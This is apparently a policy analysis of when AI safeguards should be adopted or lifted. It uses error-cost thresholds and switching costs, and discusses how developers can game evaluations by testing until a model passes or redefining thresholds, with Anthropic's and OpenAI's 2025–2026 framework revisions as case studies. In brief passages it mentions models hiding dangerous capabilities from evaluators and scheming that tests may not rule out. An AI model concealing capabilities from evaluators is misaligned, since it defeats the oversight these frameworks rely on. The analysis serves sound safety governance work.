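1. A developer should follow whichever policy has the lower expected cost of error.
2. That depends only on whether *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above *C*/(*C* + *L*).
3. Neither *p* nor the cut-off depends on which policy is already in force.
4. So the developer should adopt safeguards when *p* is above the cut-off and lift them when it is below.

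These premises come straight from the error-cost formula. Supporters of a hurdle, meaning extra evidence before a precaution comes off, reason differently:

1. Evidence that a model is safe is often less reliable than it looks, and changing safeguards has costs of its own.
2. The error-cost formula leaves these problems out.
3. They matter more when a developer lifts a precaution than when it adopts one.
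4. So *p* should have to fall well below the cut-off before the safeguards come off.

Finkel's rule for carcinogens and the "clearly superior" standard both require extra evidence to overturn a default. The reasons for the first premise come from economics, statistics and research on companies seeking a regulator's approval.

A third group would make some precautions easier to lift than to adopt:

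1. Decision-makers adopt some precautions only because nobody has looked for evidence.
2. The lack of evidence is then all that supports the precaution.
3. Decent evidence removes that support, even if it falls short of what the decision would usually require.
4. So the precaution should yield once decent evidence arrives.

In its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission accepted part of this argument. It said precautionary measures should last only while the data remain "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive" and the risk seems too high to impose on society. This does not go as far as the third premise, because decent data can still be inconclusive.

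### Counting the cost of an error twice

The main objection to a hurdle is Bayesian. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 5, the 4.8% cut-off already reflects that missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one. Demanding stronger proof of safety for the same reason counts that difference twice.

If the developer lifts safeguards only when *p* is below half the cut-off, or about 2.4%, it is acting as if missing a dangerous model were 41 times as bad as keeping safeguards on a safe one. If a safety team, a release committee and a board each halve the original cut-off in turn, it falls to 0.6% and the implied ratio rises to 167, although nobody has argued for that figure. If 41 is the right ratio, the developer should say so and also use 2.4% as the cut-off for adopting safeguards.

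Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, distinguish courts, which have to make practical decisions, from critical discussions, in which people often only want to raise or lower their confidence in a claim and it may not matter whether that confidence passes any particular threshold. This distinction fits Jeffrey's division of labour between testers and decision-makers. The consequences of error should affect a release committee's threshold, not the testers' estimate of *p*.

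An argument for a hurdle must therefore rest on something that *p*, *L* and *C* leave out. If it only gives a reason to think *p* is higher than it looks, the developer should raise *p* instead.

### Precautions adopted for lack of evidence

The case for making some precautions easier to lift contains a good point about how fast an estimate should move. Suppose two teams both expect a model to succeed at 10% of dangerous tasks. One team is guessing, and its guess carries about as much information as ten attempts would. The other has watched a closely related model make 1,000 attempts. Both then see the new model fail 90 times in a row. The first team's estimate drops to 1%, while the second team's drops only to 9.2%. (The second team should also ask whether its old data still apply.)

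A modest amount of evidence can therefore justify dropping a precaution that rests on ignorance, with no change in the standard. Even so, a decent test may not be enough. In the earlier example, passing a test that catches only half of dangerous models lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 12%, which is still far above the cut-off. Besides the lack of evidence, the harm that could come from missing a dangerous model also supports the precaution.

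### The cost of changing safeguards

Switching costs do add something new. Suppose each change, whether it adds or removes safeguards, causes a loss of *k* = 2 units through engineering work and disruption to customers. Let *L* and *C* be the losses until the next review.

A developer without safeguards should adopt them if the switching cost plus the expected cost of needless safeguards is lower than the expected cost of going without:

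*k* + (1 − *p*)*C* < *pL*, which rearranges to *p* > (*C* + *k*)/(*C* + *L*) = 7/105, or 6.7%

A developer that already has safeguards should drop them if the switching cost plus the expected cost of going without is lower than the cost of keeping them:

*k* + *pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* < (*C* − *k*)/(*C* + *L*) = 3/105, or 2.9%

The developer should leave its safeguards as they are when its estimate of *p* is between 2.9% and 6.7%. This two-threshold rule stops noisy results from flipping the decision back and forth. Suppose safeguards are on, and six reviews in a row put *p* at 4.1%, 5.5%, 3.8%, 5.2%, 4.4% and 6.0%. A developer with a single cut-off of 4.8% would change its safeguards six times. It would lose 12 units by making those changes and save about 2.1 units from the three periods without safeguards. With two thresholds, it would change nothing. Some of these swings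 would also shrink if the team pooled its results instead of treating each review as a fresh start.

The gap is a weaker argument for a hurdle than it first appears, because it extends equally far on both sides of 4.8%, so the switching cost makes safeguards as hard to adopt as to lift. The gap favours caution only when lifting safeguards costs more than adopting them. If the safeguards are already built, so that adopting them costs 0.5 units and lifting them costs 2, the threshold is 5.2% for adopting them and 2.9% for lifting them. If adopting them costs 4 units because they must first be built, and lifting them costs 0.5, the thresholds are 8.6% and 4.3%, and most of the extra burden falls on adoption.

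The gap also narrows when a decision lasts longer. If the next review is four times as far away, *L* becomes 400 and *C* becomes 20, and the thresholds move to 5.2% and 4.3%.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out a fuller version for a company deciding whether to enter or leave a market while prices move at random. The company enters at a higher price than the one at which it leaves, so it may stay after the conditions that attracted it have gone. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found it significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small. The thresholds of 2.9% and 6.7% leave out the value of waiting for more information, so a developer that expects frequent news should probably use a somewhat wider gap. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap tends to widen as unrecoverable costs grow, but that the effect of more volatility can depend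 on the source of the uncertainty.

Some changes cannot be reversed. A developer that has switched off a filter on its own service can switch it back on for 2 units, but it cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. If it publishes the weights shortly before a useful test, it can no longer act on the result. In the earlier testing example, testing before release was worthwhile whenever *p* was above about 1.1%, so a developer about to publish weights should wait for the test if *p* is above that level, even if it has fallen below 2.9%. This extra requirement applies only while more evidence is on the way.

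### Testing until the model passes

Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or about 23%

A developer that reports only the pass will seem to have much better evidence than it has. How much better depends on what the reviewer knows. If a safe model passes the same test 90% of the time, the evidence is worth the following:

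| What the reviewer knows | How likely this is from a safe model, compared with a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| The model passed the only test | 18 times as likely |
| The model passed at least one of five tests | 4.4 times as likely |
| The model passed one test and failed four | About 1/450 as likely |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of two practices that produce false findings in studies of how AI affects people. Researchers may test many hypotheses without correcting for the number of tests, or analyse the same data in several ways and publish only the analysis that gave a significant result.

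Counting every test prevents developers from gaining an advantage by repeating tests, without raising the bar for clearing a model. People sometimes treat repeated testing as a reason to raise the bar, but a higher bar protects a reviewer only against the number of tests it was designed for. If the bar gave a dangerous model only a 1% chance of passing each test, five tests would wrongly clear it 4.9% of the time, but a developer that secretly ran 20 would have an 18% chance of getting a pass. A higher bar also penalises developers that test once and report honestly.

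In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) use an e-process, a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected score is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A developer can therefore check the results after every attempt and stop at any time without exceeding that 1 in 20 limit.

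For example, a developer might test the hypothesis that a model succeeds in at least 1% of attempts. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, and each success divides it by 10. If the true success rate is 1%, these changes balance out on average. The score reaches 20 after 332 straight failures, and each success adds about 254 to the number of failures needed. A fixed test needs 299 straight failures for the same 5% risk, so being able to stop at any time requires 33 more attempts. The developer has to include every attempt in the score, because the guarantee would no longer hold if it could discard a bad run and start again from 1.

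*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A public record of planned tests would make a missing result easier to notice. The EU's six-month wait between requests for reassessment limits repeated attempts more crudely.

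### Evidence from a company that wants to release

A developer usually runs the tests, holds the results and benefits from a pass. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer would report a pass whatever the result. A safe model is then only 3.8 times as likely as a dangerous one to have a reported pass, instead of 18 times. If *p* started at 20%, the pass lowers it to 6.1%, and the safeguards should stay on. If the reviewer trusted the report completely, *p* would fall to 1.4%.

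A harder test would help little, because the same suspicion would leave *p* at 5.3% even if a dangerous model had only a 1% chance of passing. If having an outside organisation run the original test cut the chance of an unreliable report from 20% to 2%, *p* would fall to 1.9%. Distrust of the developer should be included in the estimate of *p*, and checking the evidence is the way to reduce that distrust.

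A better argument for a stricter test applies when a company might gamble on passing an honest one. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) imagine a company that can spend $10 million on a drug trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of approval and an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million and runs it. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless. Cutting a useless drug's chance of approval to 0.5% makes the gamble unprofitable again.

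Here a stricter test changes who applies, which adjusting *p* after the result cannot do. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) makes the general point that a statistical rule is not only a way to evaluate data but also affects whether a developer runs the experiment and discloses what it knows. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) show how an approver can anticipate this behaviour and choose a threshold that balances both kinds of error.

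How strict the test for overturning a default should be depends on how much a company gains from a false pass. Suppose an AI company can test a model for $2 million. If failing means adding safeguards that cost $20 million in lost sales, testing a model that should fail is profitable on average only when the chance of a false pass is above 10%. If failing means giving up a release worth $1 billion, it is profitable at any chance above 0.2%. The test can therefore be much less strict when the default allows release with safeguards than when it blocks release.

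The calculation assumes that the company knows whether its product works. An AI developer may be unsure what its own model can do, although it generally knows more than the regulator.

Chugg and colleagues extend this approach to rewards that arrive in stages. Suppose testing costs a company $10 million. A regulator could grant access to vetted researchers when the evidence score reaches 5, to businesses when it reaches 20 and to the public when it reaches 100. If these stages are worth $15 million, $60 million and $400 million to the company, the expected reward for a dangerous model is at most

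15/5 + 60/20 + 400/100 = 10

or $10 million, which is no more than the company paid for the tests. The evidence required rises with the value of each stage, so an early favourable result earns only limited access.

### Whether developers or evaluators should bear the burden

These incentives are part of a wider dispute about who should bear the burden of proof. In *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) criticized some people who test language models for assuming a model was safe if they looked for danger and found none. Akash wanted companies to prove safety instead, with a government body or its delegate reviewing the evidence.

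The newsletter version of the essay, *Shifting the burden of proof*, gives three main reasons. First, the possible harm, which includes human extinction, is far greater than the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades earlier. Second, evaluators may be unable to detect some dangers, especially if a model hides them. Third, developers will have more money, expertise and access to models than outside auditors. The essay compares this to drug regulation, where the manufacturer does the research and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it.

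The first two reasons support a strict default, but the error-cost formula already accounts for both. Extreme harm raises *L*, and weak tests keep *p* high after a clean result. Only the difference in resources directly concerns who should produce the evidence. It is a strong reason because a developer can usually answer a question about its own model much more easily than an outsider. Buhl and colleagues add that safety cases let developers choose the methods best suited to a particular system.

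In the LessWrong discussion of *Reframing the burden of proof*, some readers agreed with the conclusion but disliked the word "proof". One preferred "burden of evidence", since in practice a company would report how much red teaming it had done without finding a problem. Another argued that requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt would ban AI development, because no developer could comply. Such a rule makes sense when people know that some types of product are safe and want companies to show that they are using one, but nobody knows which types of AI model, if any, are safe.

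The strength of this objection depends on the danger and on what happens if the developer fails to overturn the default. A few hundred clean attempts may be enough to rule out a narrow capability, but there may be no achievable test that rules out scheming. If the default only requires safeguards, though, even one that nobody can overturn amounts to a ban only when no available safeguard would satisfy the regulator.

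*Affirmative safety* (2024) describes a more achievable requirement. Developers would have to provide evidence that they understand how their systems work and have safeguards that keep certain risks below acceptable levels. A developer could meet the safeguards requirement without showing that a dangerous ability is absent.

Other commenters thought the FDA was a poor model because, like Viscusi and Zeckhauser, they considered it too slow to approve useful medicines. One suggested aviation regulation instead. Another replied that AI regulators would face the same criticism as the FDA, because people notice when a regulator withholds something useful but rarely object to excessive caution in aviation. Another worry was that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one go first. This matters most when a regulator can bind only some developers.

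In the EU, the burden of proof depends on the product. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. When authorities act under the precautionary principle, they can require a producer to prove that its product is not dangerous, but they must decide this case by case.

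The fairest arrangement for AI splits the two burdens. A credible sign of danger from anyone should be enough to meet the burden of production and oblige the developer to respond. The developer should then carry the burden of persuasion, because it can investigate more easily and is asking other people to accept the risk. Outside reviewers should see every relevant result, including failed tests, and run some of the tests themselves.

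### The ratchet objection

Critics of a hurdle can object that it works like a ratchet, so that safeguards accumulate and never come off. Suppose each yearly review has a 20% chance of wrongly adding a particular safeguard, and no review ever removes one. The chance that the unnecessary safeguard is in place after ten years is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

This is the same problem as testing a model until it passes, but in the opposite direction. When an error can happen in only one direction and nothing corrects it, repetition makes it very likely.

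Switching costs can produce the same result without anyone intending it. If removing safeguards costs 5 units or more in the example above, the lower threshold drops to zero, so the safeguards stay on however safe the model appears. Reviewers who looked further ahead might find removal worthwhile, since the switching cost arises only once but the cost of the safeguards recurs every period.

The objection is weaker when models keep becoming more capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have not withdrawn any ratings, for example, but that may only be because stronger models followed. Adding more safeguards may be right as the danger grows. The ratchet is a more serious problem for individual measures, such as a filter that duplicates a newer one and still blocks legitimate questions.

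People also tend to prefer whatever is already in place, which psychologists call status quo bias. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test to detect it. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction should consider changing it in the other. If that seems bad too, they should explain why the present level is the best one. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test needs modifying and disputes the burden of proof that Bostrom and Ord attach to it.

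A release committee can use a simpler version by asking whether it would adopt its current safeguards today if it didn't have them. With thresholds of 2.9% and 6.7%, a committee that puts *p* at 3.5% would answer no, but the switching cost is still a good reason to keep them. If *p* is 2%, the switching cost no longer justifies keeping the safeguards, and a committee that keeps them anyway needs another reason.

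An expiry date can force the committee to reconsider a default. It should trigger a new decision, because if the safeguards ended automatically, a developer could escape them by waiting. Suppose a developer adopts safeguards and promises a laboratory trial within six months. If it hasn't run the trial by then, the safeguards should stay. If it has given an outside evaluator everything needed and the evaluator is late, the committee should decide on the evidence it has and not hold the delay against the developer. This rule gives the developer a reason to test and prevents the evaluator from prolonging the safeguards through inaction.

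### When the default is permissive

Overturning a permissive, or lenient, default means adding safeguards, so a general rule that defaults should be hard to overturn would protect the risky option. The reasons for a hurdle change as follows:

| Reason | Overturning a strict default | Overturning a permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Each change costs 2 units | *p* must fall below 2.9% | *p* must rise above 6.7% |
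| Repeated testing | A developer may test until the model passes | A critic may test until the model fails |
| Incentives | The developer has the evidence and wants to bring it forward | The developer has the evidence and may prefer not to look |

If a safe model fails 10% of tests by bad luck, a critic who runs five independent tests has a 41% chance of seeing at least one failure. Critics should therefore report every test too. But if a model breaks into a well-protected system once, and reviewers confirm that it had no hidden help, a hundred earlier failed attempts show only that the ability is unreliable. A single failed attempt can never establish that a model lacks the ability, so evidence of danger can sometimes settle a question faster than evidence of safety, even under equal standards.

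The incentive problem is harder to solve under a permissive default, because the outsiders who have to overturn it may lack access to the model. Requiring extra evidence to overturn the default would make this worse. The regulator should instead set a low burden of production. For example, a credible report that a model had helped with one stage of an attack could oblige the developer to run an agreed set of tests within 30 days, with safeguards in place until the results arrive. The threshold for keeping those safeguards afterwards would still depend on how much harm would come from removing them wrongly compared with keeping them unnecessarily.

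## Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Rules for adopting and overturning a default depend on the underlying threshold staying the same. The European Commission can change its compute threshold only through a procedure that lets the Parliament and the Council object, but an AI company can rewrite its own threshold at any time, even while deciding whether its newest model has crossed it.

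Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it scores 70% or more on some test, and a new model scores 66%. The company's answer could change because of:

- **a new finding:** better elicitation raises the model's score to 72%;
- **a new default:** the company decides to treat any model within five points of the threshold as above it;
- **a new definition:** the company decides that danger begins at 60% or 80%, or that the test measured the wrong skill.

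Outsiders can still compare a model with earlier ones after a new finding or a new default assumption. Changing the threshold's definition makes that comparison harder, and it can reclassify a result from dangerous to safe even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. Anthropic's threshold for AI research has gone through all three kinds of change.

### From a finding to a default

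If AI speeds up AI research, models may improve faster than people can test them and build safeguards. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in September 2023. In March 2025 it split its AI research thresholds into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could make models improve dramatically faster.

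On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required the company to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

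Anthropic did much of this work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and it published the report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged the model to be "below the threshold", but the default had changed. The new trigger was also easier to apply, because it is simpler to test whether a model outperforms Opus 4.5 than whether it could replace a junior researcher.

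Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The company would now publish regular Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, so it no longer had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold before analysing the danger.

### What counts as doubling

Version 3.0 described the research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement and said the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance.

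The two readings can give very different answers. Suppose researchers spend half of each project waiting for experiments to run, and AI speeds up only the other half. If they do that half twice as fast, the project takes 75% as long, so progress is 1.33 times as fast. If they do it 12 times as fast, progress is still only 1.85 times as fast.

By mid-2026, Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold on the productivity reading. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumed that the code was as good as before and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed.

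Anthropic chose the better definition, because the danger comes from models improving too fast for safeguards to keep up, and productivity matters only if it contributes to such rapid improvement. But the choice made the threshold harder to reach when the company was already close to it under the other definition. Anthropic could have reduced suspicion by publishing its assessment under both definitions.

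*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways the policy's threshold can now be met. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling.

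### METR's reviews

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

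One answer can matter in a small survey. If none of 15 staff surveyed think a model could replace a junior researcher, the 95% upper limit on the share of all staff who think so is about 18%. If one of the 15 thinks so, the limit rises to about 28%.

METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was incapable of such research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. But Anthropic's method might have missed the danger in a more capable model.

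The next Risk Report, published in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models. It therefore had to rely more on signs of how fast its research was moving, which it said pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

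On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again rated the risk as low, partly because the model's ability to accelerate research was "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if the trend is well below the threshold and not rising quickly. If successive models multiplied the pace of progress by 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1, all three might be in line with the trend even though the last would be over the threshold.

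METR published two assessments on 5 November. One reviewed the August report, including the parts Anthropic had removed from the public version. As Zinner recounts, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

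Readers can't tell from "less than a factor of 2" how close the company was, because the phrase is true even of 1.97. A factor of 1.97 would clearly have failed the "sufficiently far below" test that Anthropic applied to Opus 4.

For its other assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). If 1.9 is the median and the uncertainty above it is roughly lognormal, there is about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled.

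METR also looked beyond the benchmark trend. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

Whether progress has doubled depends as much on the choice of baseline as on the measurement. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, progress would have been 1.18 times as fast, so AI multiplies the current pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Progress is then almost double its past pace, but well short of double the pace the company would achieve today without AI. Anthropic's policy refers to both baselines, so a company that says progress has or hasn't doubled should give the figure for each.

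### Three filings and a system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out the day before the third version.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
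| 2 November | First amendment | In the past, it had not identified one until afterwards, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

According to the 10 November filing, Anthropic made this determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The filing omitted an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

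The card and the filing are consistent because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expected pace. The policy allows Anthropic to meet the threshold based on what it expects, so the determination was a new finding under the existing definition. But the question had changed a great deal since February, when Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 itself could automate entry-level research. By November, the company could be over the threshold even if none of its released models was.

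In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes the card's judgement, arguing that METR's estimate left Anthropic no basis for confidence that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold. The estimate was for a newer internal model, Model 4, but thezvi considers the two models reasonably close in capability. He also notes that METR had tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

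If a company does its research with a stronger internal version of a model, the released version's rating is a poor guide to how fast the company can improve its next model. The rating should therefore cover the strongest model that staff use for research.

Two days after Anthropic disclosed its determination in the prospectus, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. The policy's plans for that stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for security threats from people and models.

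On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). He also said Anthropic had postponed training its next model. The 14-day wait is a new default with a fixed end, so it will be useful only if Anthropic tests the model during that time and extends the wait when the results are bad or unclear.

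techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the wait. The post also points out that the October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

### Why a forecast can be a better trigger

Evidence about the pace of research arrives late. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and AI doubles that rate, adding an extra 1.25 points a month. If individual models vary so much that reviewers need a score four points above the old trend to notice a change, the extra progress takes 3.2 months to accumulate. If the resulting model is tested four months after the research, reviewers notice the change after 7.2 months. By then, the company has made progress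 that would have taken more than 14 months at the old rate.

Anthropic ran into this problem with an earlier Mythos model in April 2026. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* reports that the model's system card showed it scoring above the company's previous trend. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the identifiable gains to human research, but said this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly. The trend also couldn't show how much the model itself would speed up research, because that effect would take another few months to appear.

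A forecast lets a company act before the acceleration shows up in test scores. It is useful only if the company starts preparing when it makes the forecast and has said how likely the event must be to count as expected. "Expect" could mean a probability above 50%, but that would be a lenient standard. Under the 4.8% cut-off used earlier, a developer that saw a 30% chance of crossing the threshold within six months would already take precautions.

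Outsiders can't readily check forecasts that a company keeps secret. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. The filing didn't specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

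That is a good reason to delay publication, but a company can still give its forecasts to an outside reviewer before the results arrive and publish them once they are no longer sensitive. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to each of ten independent predictions, and only five come true. If those probabilities were right, the chance of a record this bad or worse would be about 1 in 600, so reviewers would have a strong reason to distrust the company's next forecast.

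### The charge of moved goalposts

Critics had accused Anthropic of weakening its promises well before the 2026 rewrite. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define ASL-4, the level of protection above ASL-3, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without fully defining ASL-4. The policy at the time described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had originally promised.

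Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and that an October 2024 revision had changed the ASL levels into sets of safeguards. It had also published a marked-up document discussing the change, but the main version history did not explicitly mention that the company had dropped the promise.

In the October 2024 revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of evaluations from three months to six, which also looks convenient because it had finished one round three days late. It explained that rushed testing produced worse elicitation, which is a reasonable concern. But if the pace of progress has since doubled, models now improve as much in six months as they used to in a year, and the case for the longer interval is weaker.

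The best argument for rewriting a threshold is that early definitions can miss the threat. The AI R&D-4 threshold required that a model be able to fully automate a junior researcher's work. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from people using AI as a research assistant, so a company could double its pace without automating anyone's job. A developer that kept the old wording to honour its promise would not be testing for that kind of acceleration.

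Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2026, when version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". This reason may be sound, but a company could give it for almost any change. To make it convincing, the company should describe a dangerous case that the old wording would miss or a harmless one that it would catch.

### OpenAI's rewrite and the clauses about rivals

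The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of its main risks and grouped nuclear and radiological threats with biological and chemical ones. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked risks and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a secondary list. A model that was unusually good at persuading people could therefore have reached a threshold under the old version, but the new version has no threshold for persuasion.

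The 2025 framework also defined a Critical level for AI that improves itself, with a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm the lagging indicator, it would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate in the meantime. The leading indicator is therefore essential, even though people will disagree more about whether a model has met it.

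Companies can also keep a threshold and change the safeguards it requires. In May 2025, the month it launched Opus 4, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. The previous wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment made ASL-3 easier to meet without changing which models needed it.

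OpenAI's framework allows a similar change if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

- confirms that the rival has done this;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

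The clause is partly reasonable, because safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. But the last condition is weak. If the rival blocks 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by blocking 25%. Most of the protection comes from the condition on overall risk, which OpenAI judges for itself. An outside reviewer should check that attackers could get the same help from the rival's model.

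Anthropic's current policy handles rivals differently. It separates what the company plans to do alone from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (quoted in Zinner). This is more candid than a promise with an escape clause, but it leaves outsiders with fewer commitments to hold the company to.

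### Rules for changing a threshold

A company that can choose its definition after seeing the results has much the same advantage as one that can test until its model passes. Suppose four definitions all seem reasonable, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing a particular dangerous model. A company that must choose in advance will miss the model 20% of the time. If it can pick whichever definition gives the answer it wants, the chance that at least one will miss the model is

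1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59, or 59%

Advance notice reduces this freedom. A company should announce a looser definition before it has test results for the first model the definition will cover. It can apply a stricter one immediately. Anthropic's log entries for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 each have the same date as the version they describe, so the log gave outsiders no time to object before the changes took effect. If a company finds that it has crossed a threshold, it should also announce this on its policy page no later than it tells investors.

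The announcement should give reasons specific enough for someone to dispute. An announcement of new wording should state which threat the old definition missed, and an announcement that a model is still below the threshold should state what result would have put it above. thezvi criticises the biology section of the Mythos 5.2 card for reporting higher scores than before without making clear how high they would need to be to cross the threshold.

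Someone outside the company should review both the new definition and the evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, to request external reviews of Risk Reports. The Trust had not requested one for the August report when thezvi discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the section on automated research, but its assessment appeared almost 12 weeks after the report. If progress is twice as fast as before, that delay covers what used to be almost 24 weeks of progress, so reviewers should give a preliminary view before the company acts on its own conclusion.

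The most useful safeguard is to apply the old definition to the current model as well as the new one. This separates the effect of the new wording from any change in the model:

| Old definition | New definition | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | Adopt the new wording and continue as before |
| Below | Above | Apply the stronger safeguards now |
| Above | Below | Keep the stronger safeguards until outside reviewers accept the reasons for the change |
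| Above | Above | Apply the stronger safeguards and adopt the new wording |

The company shouldn't have to report under every old definition forever, since that would create another ratchet. It could stop using an old definition once reviewers have accepted the new one and the company has rated two generations of models under both.

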